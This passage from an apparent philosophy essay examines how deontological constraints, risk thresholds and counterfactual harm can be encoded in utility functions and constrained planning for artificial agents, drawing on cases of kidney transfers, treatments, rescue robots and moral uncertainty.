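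Cumulative filtration adds up different duties within one act but not the risks of several acts, so the agglomeration problem remains. If the hospital decides together on two transfers that each have a 2% chance of breaking a promise, it expects 0.04 violations and may not make both, but each is allowed if it decides on them separately. For the joint decision, the floor is stricter than a risk threshold. If both possible promises were on the same missing page, the probability of breaking any promise would be only 2%, which a 3% threshold allows, but the expected number of broken promises would still be 0.04, which the floor forbids.

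### What the floor gives up

Filtered Maximization violates independence, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that when we decide which of two acts is better, we can ignore any possibility in which they have the same outcome. Barrington imagines a 5% limit on the risk of killing someone, and two acts that each have a 94% chance of going well and a 2% chance of killing someone. In the remaining 4%, the first act leads to a bad outcome that isn't a killing, and the second kills someone. The second act has a 6% risk in total, so the filter removes it. If we leave out the shared 2% chance of killing someone, the second act's risk falls to about 4.1%. It then passes the filter, and Filtered Maximization selects it if the first act's bad outcome is bad enough.

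Barrington doesn't think this should worry an absolutist, and he seems right. If the constraint depends on total risk, the risk that both acts share can determine whether either exceeds the limit.

He thinks the rule satisfies continuity, the axiom that rules out the lexical vector, but there is an exception at the floor. An act with exactly a 3% chance of breaking a promise passes, but with any higher chance it fails and ranks below a safe act that does much less good.

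The violation of dominance is more troubling. On this principle, one act is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever the facts are, and better in some cases. Suppose you are pointing a gun at Amber, and exactly one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. The risk of killing her is 1%. If that is within the limit, you should pull the trigger when enough people are in danger. Yet if you knew which chamber was loaded, you would never pull the trigger, because it would either kill her for certain or frighten her for no reason.

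Barrington sees good arguments on both sides. You don't know which chamber is loaded, so the ban on killing with certainty doesn't apply. But it is odd to pull the trigger when you know that learning the facts would make you refuse, whatever they are. He doubts that any absolutist who allows small risks can avoid such cases.

A third problem, which he finds harder to excuse, is that agents can get round the filter by leaving a forbidden act to chance. Suppose the hospital certainly promised the kidney to B, but giving it to A would start the chain of donations that gains 1,000 life-years. The filter forbids giving A the kidney, but it allows the hospital to toss six coins and give A the kidney only if they all come up heads, because the probability of breaking the promise is then 1/64, or about 0.016. Tossing the coins has an expected value of about 19, against 5 for keeping the promise,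 so it counts as the better act. If all six do come up heads, giving A the kidney is again a certain breach and the filter removes it. The plan therefore works only if the hospital hands the decision to a machine that doesn't reapply the filter.

### Probabilities or kinds of act

COST and Filtered Maximization both multiply how much something matters by how likely it is. Tenenbaum calls this the multiplicative model, and his definition includes rules that use the product only to set a cut-off. In his example, a driver is taking food to a town with a famine. The road may be too slow, and the short way crosses farmland where children often play out of the driver's sight. The driver is not permitted to cross the farmland, but is required to in harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away.

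Tenenbaum thinks that such cases support only the claim that if an act is permissible because it is likely to achieve some end, it stays permissible when it becomes more likely to achieve that end and nothing else changes. This condition is much weaker than an exchange rate between the risk to the children and the risk that the food arrives too late, and a rule can meet it without multiplying anything.

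He also questions what the product would measure. Someone who wants to maximize value has a reason to compare expected values. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a 2% chance of telling a lie is 2% as disrespectful.

On Tenenbaum's own view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and risk changes which kind of act is available. Killing someone, seriously endangering someone, and doing something without being able to guarantee everyone's safety are different kinds of act. Because the driver doesn't know whether there are children in the field, he can't choose to cross it without hitting anyone, only whether to cross a field where there may be children. Similarly, the hospital would be choosing whether to give A the kidney after searching its records and finding no promise. If giving A the kidney after that search treats B with proper respect, the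 hospital may do it without deciding how many life-years a promise is worth.

Tenenbaum also finds it plausible that a tiny change in risk can't by itself make a forbidden act permissible. If you may not shoot at an attacker because you would probably hit a bystander, aiming a millimetre further away from her doesn't make the shot permissible. A floor of −0.03 violates this principle, since at the floor the smallest change in risk can change whether an act is permissible. But enough small changes would turn a serious risk into a trivial one, so the verdict has to change somewhere. He suggests that permissibility may be indeterminate in between, or may depend on which alternatives are available.

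He gives another case in which small differences seem not to matter. Three people are drowning in one bay and three in another, and you can reach only one bay. Your chance of arriving in time is 0.98 for the right bay and 0.97 for the left. He thinks you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, even with twenty people in each bay. A defender of expected utility can say that fairness has some value. Tossing a coin lowers the expected number of lives saved by 0.015 with three people in each bay and by 0.1 with twenty. With ten thousand in each bay, it lowers that number by 50, and it is much harder to believe that you may toss the coin.

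The strongest reply to Tenenbaum draws on Lazar's defence of multiplying by probability. Any risky choice depends on both what is at stake and how likely it is, so we need some way to combine the two. Tenenbaum's kinds of act don't remove this need, because whether the driver seriously endangers children depends on how likely they are to be in the field. If the agent's knowledge matters morally, Lazar would put it into the utilities, like any other moral reason. He thinks that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the act is worse if the victim was more likely to be innocent given what she knew at the time, because taking a bigger risk shows more disrespect. Similarly, if you could save a stranger's life with a phone call but have no way of knowing whom to call, you have no duty to make the call.

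Suppose, then, that the disvalue of breaking a promise is 1,000p, where p was the probability of breaking it. The expected penalty is

p × 1,000p = 1,000p²

The expected disvalue is 1,000 for a certain breach but only 0.4 for a 2% risk, compared with 20 if the disvalue of a breach is always 1,000. The agent still multiplies utilities by probabilities, but disrespect no longer has to be proportional to risk. The drawback is that the utility of the same broken promise now depends on how likely it was.

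Tenenbaum grants that some function will match almost any set of verdicts, but objects that the more complicated the function is, the less likely it is to explain why the acts are wrong. This seems fair to me for the squared penalty, where the explanation comes from the idea of disrespect and the formula only records it. The objection matters less to someone who only wants a model that gives the right verdicts. Tenenbaum expects his approach to work mostly without numerical probabilities, which may suit a driver deciding whether to cross a field. A programmer would still have to specify how likely it must be that children are in the field before crossing counts as seriously endangering them.

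## Can a utility function count harm done, and not only how things turn out?

Several of the rules for risk use the number of killings or broken promises that an act might involve, so someone has to decide which deaths count as killings. Counting deaths and survivals can't distinguish a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to save five from one who treats five patients instead of one. A model can distinguish them if it also includes what would have happened to each patient otherwise. A utility function that includes this comparison captures a good part of the duty not to harm. But no experiment can fully reveal what would have happened otherwise, and the function misses wrongs that leave nobody worse off.

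### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Natural recovery, resistance to treatment 1 and the allergy are independent of each other.

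With treatment 1, 50 out of 100 patients would have recovered anyway and the drug cures 30 of the other 50, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but 10 of the 20 patients who die would have recovered without treatment.

| Per 100 patients | Survive | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
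| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

A utility function that depends only on survival gives both treatments the same value, 0.8. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

To put a number on this, they start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the act with a stated default action, ā. For a patient who received a and had outcome y, the harm is

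h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}, summed over the outcomes y* she might have had under ā

Because of the maximum, an outcome counts as harm only if the patient would have done better under the default. Let the default be no treatment, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. A patient who dies on treatment 2 had a 50% chance of recovering without it, so the harm to her is 0.5. Since 20% of patients on treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.1. A patient who dies on treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.

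Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a

For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. For example, it will accept a treatment that kills ten more patients if the treatment also saves ten others.

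### Subtracting the harm

The proposed remedy is a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, y) = U(a, y) − λ · h(a, y)

The number λ is the agent's aversion to harm, and someone has to choose it or elicit it from the people concerned. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary utility. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If treatment 2 were the only one available, it would score 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so an agent with λ above 3 would withhold it. Fifty patients in every hundred would then die instead of twenty. Like an agent bound by a moral constraint, it would refuse to kill ten people even to save forty.

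With a finite λ, though, a large enough benefit still justifies any harm. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Multiplying by twenty raises the expected return to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The expected harm is about $158, so an assistant with a λ of 10 still multiplies the investment by twenty. It chooses the $10 trade only when λ is above about 12.

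An assistant that penalises variance, as investors often do, never makes the safe trade. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because variance doesn't distinguish losses the assistant caused from losses due to the market.

A designer could avoid counterfactuals in the original case by subtracting extra utility for every death on treatment 2, but this fails if the agent moves to a population in which the two drugs have swapped effects. Every survival rate is the same as before, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which now causes the fatal allergy, even after retraining on the new survival data. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the same problem affects any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the act and its actual outcome. Some change in how acts produce outcomes will lead an agent with that objective to choose an act when another would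 do at least as much expected good with less harm. The proof does not establish how often such a change would happen.

They also apply the penalty to doses of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a statistical model learned from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Utility is the reduction in a patient's symptoms, and harm is how much worse she does than she would have without the drug. The dose with the best average effect is 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowers the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% cuts it by 90%.

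These figures come from a model, and nobody tested the lower doses on new patients for this purpose. The utility function also leaves out side effects, which many people would call the harm of a drug. The calculation assumes that a single random term determines how a patient would respond at every dose, including zero. The trials behind the model couldn't test this assumption because no patient was on two doses at once.

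### What to compare the act with

Suppose a doctor leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. If the default is no treatment, the doctor followed the default, so she caused no harm. If the default is treatment 1 because clinical guidelines required it, leaving a patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3, because half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those.

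Richens and colleagues use pairs of cases like this to separate harming from failing to benefit. A passer-by with no duty of care doesn't harm a patient by walking on, but a doctor who neglects her duty does. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs Bob has paid for does harm him. The physical facts could be the same in each pair. The verdicts differ because the defaults differ, and we choose the default by asking what the person was owed. The formula therefore depends on a prior judgment about duties, which Richens and colleagues leave to the user.

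### Harm through causation

Comparing an act with a default gives odd results when something else would have caused the same loss. For example, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, but a rebel group was about to kill them all anyway. None of the refugees would have been better off without the bomb, yet the drone surely harmed them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses such cases to argue that harm requires a proper account of causation.

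They begin with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and there is also a default utility, d. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- The act, rather than some alternative act, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, we change the act in the model and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other variables at their actual values. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live. The bomb therefore caused their deaths, and if d is the utility of being alive, the bomb also harmed them.

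The default utility, d, distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if d includes a tip, and that assumption is plausible in the United States but less so in much of Europe. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be disagreeing about d.

Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him more severely. The car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that alternative,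 and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Richens and colleagues can also find harm in cases like the drone's by using a second version of their measure, which leaves out effects that pass through certain causal routes, such as other people's reactions. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose which routes to leave out, so a modeller can choose them to get the answer they want. Beckers and colleagues avoid this choice in their own definition by allowing any variable to be held fixed, but Richens and colleagues think that makes harm too easy to establish.

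In their example, a soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to rescue him, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way. Under the causal definition, we may hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting one.

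That verdict seems wrong, because no rescue could have worked, but it follows from the same reasoning we used in the drone case, where we held fixed that the rebels didn't attack. The obvious moral difference is that the drone killed people, while the officer only failed to save someone. Deontologists wanted a formal account of that distinction, and holding variables fixed doesn't provide one.

The accounts also disagree about the two treatments. In a later paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount of harm. As Richens and colleagues describe it, the measure compares the actual outcome o with the best outcome o′ that the act prevented, but counts nothing above the default:

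harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Let d be the utility of survival, and let the doctor's alternatives include both treatments. Under either treatment, 20 patients in 100 die, and the other treatment would have saved 16 of them. If we take a simple average over patients, both treatments have an expected harm of 0.16, so expected harm no longer gives a reason to prefer treatment 1. If we compare each treatment only with no treatment, the expected harm is again 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

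Richens and colleagues think this counts against the measure, because people usually call a drug harmful when it leaves patients worse off than they would be without it. But a default utility has an advantage when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the recommended drug is the default action, giving it can't count as harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should then be no treatment. That solves this case, but a doctor who neglects to give the drug would then harm no one. With a default utility set at survival, both the neglect and the reaction can count as harm.

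### A cycle of three treatments

An agent that compares acts by the harm they do might also rank them inconsistently. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. The example has six outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
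| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Suppose a hospital can give patients no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics, and it switches whenever the new option would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics leave about 58% of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave about 58% better off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave about 69% worse off than no treatment would. The hospital would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.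 Even if the outcomes are not independent, the first two figures are at least 50% and the third is at least two thirds, so the hospital would still follow this cycle.

According to Sawant and Stensrud, the problem arises because this rule ignores how much better or worse off each patient is, so avoiding death counts for no more than avoiding nausea. The rule also changes its baseline at every step.

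Richens and colleagues' formula does take the size of a harm into account, and it avoids the cycle because it gives each treatment a single score. If we use the ranks as utilities, every treatment has an expected utility of 3.5. With no treatment as the default and independent outcomes, strong antibiotics have an expected harm of 0.83 and weak ones 0.69. For any positive λ, the ranking from best to worst is therefore no treatment, weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics.

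A harm-averse agent won't cycle through the treatments, even if the current treatment becomes the new default after each change. By the theorem about benefit and harm, the agent changes treatment only when that raises expected utility, and a series of increases can't lead back to the start. But since the three treatments have equal expected utility and any change would harm someone, each hospital keeps the treatment it already has. Two hospitals with identical patients could then insist on different treatments, each on the ground that changing would do harm.

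Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition called interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current one. Rankings by expected utility are always transitive, but they depend heavily on the utilities chosen. One set of utilities that respects the order of the six outcomes ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another such set reverses the ranking. The definition also ranks the original two treatments equally, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%. Anyone who thinks doctors are right to prefer treatment 1 will therefore need more than this definition to justify that preference.

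### What a trial cannot show

A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes the problems this creates for policies based on counterfactual harm, without taking a side on them. A perfect randomised trial of treatment 2 would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. Those rates are compatible with an expected harm of 0, if the allergy affects only people who would have died anyway, and with 0.2, if it affects only people who would have recovered. The figure of 0.1 came from assuming that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered without treatment.

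A trial of treatment 1 would produce the same two survival rates and the same range of possible harm, so a doctor couldn't tell the two treatments apart from survival data alone. This uncertainty can also affect whether she should treat at all. If λ is 2 and only treatment 2 is available, it scores 0.6 when the harm is 0.1 and 0.4 when the harm is 0.2. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so she should treat in the first case but not the second, and the trial can't show which case she is in.

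Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal model. If it doesn't, they say, it can still calculate an upper limit on the harm. For these survival rates the limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so a cautious agent would treat them alike. Other researchers narrow the range by adding data on patients who chose their own treatment, or by assuming that patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on another. The extra data usually still leave a range of possible values, and no experiment can test the assumption. One could also choose the treatment with the smallest worst-case regret, but Sarvet and Stensrud point out that other reasonable rules for handling uncertainty would lead to different decisions.

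They also say that, in general, more people will die if policy-makers maximise counterfactual utilities. When the agent withheld treatment 2, for example, there were thirty more deaths per hundred patients. A deontologist will accept that constraints can lead to more deaths, but patients might reasonably ask whom this one protects. Before treatment, nobody knows which patients the drug would harm, and each patient has an 80% chance of surviving with it and a 50% chance without it. Even afterwards, survival records don't show whether a particular patient would have lived if the treatment decision had been different, so a hospital can't check directly whether its policy reduced harm.

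Doctors can often tell whether a patient died of the disease or of the drug, which is a simpler question. If the description of an outcome includes the cause of death, an ordinary utility function can penalise deaths from the drug and so prefer treatment 1. It would penalise all twenty deaths from the allergy, including those of the ten patients who would have died anyway. That may be the better count for a constraint against killing, because killing someone who is about to die is still killing. The designer would have to rely on doctors identifying the cause correctly, but she wouldn't need to know how many of the twenty would have recovered.

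### Coherent preferences about what might have been

Critics have also argued that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms of rational choice. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrate this with a game of Russian roulette in which you choose between two guns, the first with a 1 in 6 chance of killing you and the second with a 1 in 7 chance. Suppose you get 1 point for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed you, and half a point for surviving with the second when the first would have killed you. If the two chances are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/42 and the second 3/42, so maximizing your expected score means choosing the gun that is more likely to kill you.

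Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same function can make sense elsewhere. Suppose a judge can release an arrestee or demand cash bail, and the numbers are the same. Bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of arrestees but cause one for about 12%. A judge might well give more weight to the harm the state does by intervening. This seems right, and it suggests why roulette is different. Release is a natural default for the judge, but neither gun is a default for the player, so he has no reason to count the two kinds of death differently.

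In ordinary decision theory, an outcome is what actually happens. For Koch and colleagues, an outcome also includes the decision and what would have happened under every other decision. "She took treatment 2 and died, but would have lived untreated" and "she took treatment 2 and died, and would have died untreated" are then different outcomes. Their main result is a proof that preferences over probabilities of these larger outcomes satisfy the four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) exactly when they correspond to maximising the expected value of some counterfactual utility function. As they acknowledge, this is the classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern applied to a larger set of outcomes. They also identify the extra axiom, indifference to what would have happened under the acts not chosen, that would make such an agent an ordinary utility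 maximiser.

This is consequentializing again, with unrealised possibilities now part of the outcome. Koch and colleagues show that an agent can care about harm and still have transitive preferences over these larger outcomes, so caring about harm needn't be irrational. But this doesn't remove the tuberculosis cycle, and they grant that transitivity can fail if we describe treatments only by their actual outcomes and compare them two at a time. Sawant and Stensrud are also right that one way of ranking treatments by harm is intransitive. Someone who thinks rational preferences should depend only on what actually happens will reject the larger outcomes, and a theorem about them gives her no reason to change her mind.

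The theorem doesn't make harm observable either. In earlier work, Koch and Imai proved that trials can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility function in every population only if the function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of a single alternative. No such sum can express harm, because a death on treatment 2 counts as harm only if the patient would have survived untreated. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rates, so a function of survival that trials can fully evaluate will score them differently only if the modeller writes in a difference, such as the extra penalty for deaths on treatment 2. That penalty would stay on treatment 2 even if the drugs swapped effects. A modeller who counts this kind of harm therefore can't rely on trials alone to measure it.

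Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest comparing each patient's chances of survival instead of her possible outcomes. That avoids the measurement problem, but treatment 2 would then count as purely beneficial, since 80% is better than 50%. Koch and colleagues also show that the proposal can violate the independence axiom, and that under mild conditions it leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility function.

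### Wrongs that harm nobody

A harm term separates the two surgeons. Suppose each life is worth 1 and the default is to do nothing. The surgeon who cuts up the healthy patient harms one person, so her act scores 5 − λ, while leaving everyone alone scores 1. She should refuse if λ is above 4. The surgeon who treats five patients harms nobody, because the sixth would have died anyway. The same reasoning applies to the bomb you planted last night. The five people it threatens will die if you now do nothing, so doing nothing adds no harm, but killing a sixth person to stop the bomb does. The weight λ therefore applies to what the agent does now, and the modeller doesn't have to label anyone's acts by hand.

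This works only if we calculate the harm to each person separately. If we add up the lives first, the operation improves the total, because five people live instead of one, and the calculation shows no harm. Richens and colleagues define harm for a single person with a single utility function, so someone has to decide how to combine harms to different people. Beckers and colleagues doubt that a probability-weighted sum is always appropriate.

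The term also doesn't distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Pushing someone in front of a trolley to stop it harms one person who would otherwise have lived, and so does diverting the trolley towards someone. Deontologists who permit only diverting the trolley would need another feature in the model.

In the case of the promised kidney, the result depends on the default. If the default is that B gets the kidney, giving it to A takes 5 life-years from B and scores 20 − 5λ, against 5 for keeping the promise, so B gets the kidney when λ is above 3. This is the same as the earlier penalty for breaking a promise, with k = 5λ. But if the default is that nobody gets the kidney, B loses nothing, and A gets it however large λ is. Only the promise gives us a reason to choose the first default. Even then, the penalty depends on how much B loses, not on the breach itself. If B stood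 to gain only a month of life, λ would have to be above 239 to protect him, although the hospital had made him the same promise.

Other wrongs involve no loss. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient and cures him has benefited him. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and never mentions it may leave her no worse off. An officer who can see no sharpshooters and stays on the bank out of laziness has failed in his duty, even though the soldier would have died anyway. The harm in each case can be zero, so multiplying it by a larger λ does not increase the penalty.

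One could reply that the patient's utility should be lower in any outcome where someone operates on him without his consent. Richens and colleagues' utility function allows this because it can depend on the act as well as the result. If the patient cares strongly about consent, the operation counts as harm. But it would not count as harm to a patient who would have been glad of the cure, whatever he said beforehand, and many deontologists would say that the surgeon still needed his permission. We could lower his utility anyway because the operation violated his rights. The harm would then depend on the violation, so the modeller would need to identify violations before calculating harm. She could equally well count them separately, using n(a) as in the earlier encodings, and keep the harm term for losses.

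## What happens when artificial agents are given both a utility function and constraints?

The harm penalty, like the earlier encodings of a constraint, scores one decision at a time. But a robot or software agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the choices it faces next, so its designer has to decide whether a constraint applies to every step or to the series as a whole.

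### A limit on violations becomes a price

The standard model for such an agent is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. To add a constraint, the designer also counts the violations at each step and sets a limit, d:

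maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total violations] ≤ d

The usual solution method drops the limit and charges the agent for violations instead:

maximise E[total reward] − k · (E[total violations] − d)

For any fixed k, this is an ordinary planning problem in which each violation carries a penalty of k. The algorithm raises k while the policy averages more than d violations and lowers it when the policy averages fewer. The agent therefore still has a finite penalty for each violation, but the algorithm calculates that penalty from the limit d, which the designer chooses.

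Suppose that in one year the hospital faces twenty decisions like the one about patient A, in which a transfer gains 15 extra life-years and has a 2% chance of breaking a promise. It also has one chance to start the chain of donations, which gains 995 life-years but certainly breaks a promise. The limit is one broken promise a year on average. All twenty transfers together would gain 300 life-years and break 0.4 promises on average. Starting the chain would reach the limit by itself but gain 995 life-years, so the best policy is to start the chain and refuse all twenty transfers. Any penalty between 750 and 995 life-years per broken promise produces the same policy.

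This is a strange way to respect promises, because the hospital breaks one deliberately and then turns twenty patients away to avoid small risks of breaking another. If the limit is 0.4, the best policy is stranger still. It starts the chain with a probability of 0.4, which gains 398 life-years on average. The penalty for breaking a promise is then exactly 995 life-years, which leaves the agent indifferent about starting the chain, so it needs a random device to stay within its limit. The optimal solution therefore involves tossing coins, which was a way round Barrington's filter.

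A ban on each violation rules out the chain however much it would gain. If the ban covers any risk of a violation, it rules out the twenty transfers as well. A penalty of 1,000 would have the same effect this year. But if next year's chain would gain 3,000 life-years, an agent with the same penalty would break the promise. A limit on the average also permits a very uneven record, such as nine years with no broken promises followed by one year with ten.

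Whichever version the designer chooses, the states have to include the relevant history. Whether giving the kidney to A breaks a promise depends on what the hospital told B last month, and an agent with no record of this can't count the breach.

### A constraint in a logic of obligation

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write norms as logical formulas, separate from the reward, and search for the most rewarding policy that satisfies them. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds someone to take her medication, helps her shower and makes her breakfast. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and she may linger over her coffee. They separate the norms from the reward because it is easy to make mistakes when designing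 a single reward that balances all this.

A typical formula requires the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of staying out of hazards until it reaches its goal. The 15% risk threshold applies to the whole journey, so many small risks can add up to a violation. Makarova and Abbas grant that such numbers may look arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components. That is a better basis than philosophers have had for their thresholds, although failure rates don't determine how much risk to other people is acceptable.

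In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever would hold if it acted optimally, so duties come from maximising some underlying value. Many deontologists would object that this reverses the explanation. But the algorithm uses only the formula, so a designer can adopt it without accepting this account of duty.

The algorithm begins with a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. It then goes through the states one by one. For each available action, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards actions below the threshold and switches to the best remaining action if this raises the expected reward. It stops when a full pass changes nothing.

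Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the final policy satisfies the constraint and that no change in a single state could improve it without breaking the constraint. Changes in several states at once might still yield a better policy. The proof also seems to have a gap, at least for the algorithm as printed. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a robot has a 0.5 chance of reaching a corridor from which success is certain. A more rewarding route through the corridor succeeds half the time. This route passes the check because 0.5 is above 0.4, but the probability of success from the start falls to 0.25. Recalculating that probability after each change would solve the problem.

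Their test problems are tiny. The algorithm found the best policy on one with four states. On a six-state grid where a robot had to reach a certain square with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71. Letting the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random helped it get past such policies. But when the robot also had to avoid a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the most successful setting.

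### Rescue robots with an assigned victim

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five agents in a simulated search and rescue. Each of 1,000 random scenarios has five victims on a 20 × 20 grid, and a user assigns the agent one victim. Any victim the agent doesn't pick up within 45 time units is lost. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm. The vehicle holds two people, and some agents make detours for victims they come across.

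| Agent | Detours for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Assigned rescues completed when hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | None | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | When utility rises | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | None | Yes | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | When utility rises and the norm permits it | Yes | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | As above, but at most one, and only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 0.811 |

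The three agents that avoid hazard zones never entered one. In a second version of the experiment, moving into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent, whose only goal was rescue. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain that the amoral agent took shorter routes through the hazards and lost so much time there that some victims' deadlines passed. Without the delay, the amoral agent did better, and the deontic agent lost almost a fifth of its rescues by obeying the norm.

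The amoral agent lost only because it ignored the delay when it chose a route. A planner that looked for the quickest route would have gone round a hazard zone whenever that saved time, and would have done at least as well as the deontic agent. So the result shows that a rule can make up for poor planning, but not that good planners do better with constraints.

The utilitarian agent is also short-sighted. It compares its present state with the state just after it picks up another victim, and having someone on board is worth 50 points. A short detour will usually score higher in this comparison, even if the assigned victim later dies as a result. We can therefore infer little from its low completion rate about an agent that maximises utility over the whole mission.

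The dutiful agent treats its assignment much like a promise. In one example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, and a detour to Sheila would make it too late to save him. The utilitarian-deontic agent goes to Sheila anyway, while the dutiful agent rescues John and then picks up Max. When hazards added no extra time, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 people per mission on average, against 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the difference to the dutiful agent's commitment to the assigned victim, but the limit of one detour may explain part of it. Keeping the commitment saved more people on average, so these figures don't show how the agent performs where a constraint matters most, which is when breaking the commitment would save more.

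### Mixing theories by degree of belief

A designer who can't decide between the utilitarian and the deontic agent could build one that gives weight to both theories. The best-known method is to score every act under each theory, multiply each score by the designer's credence in that theory (how strongly the designer believes it), and choose the act with the highest total. This is expected utility with theories in place of outcomes.

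Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show how badly it can go with an invented firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. In the right room, it can see one person who will die without help. Behind a closed door on the left there may be four people, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left room, where it would save two people on average, and scores left −1 and right −2. Its deontological theory requires it to save the person in front of it, and scores left −10,000 and right −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, so the totals are

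left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

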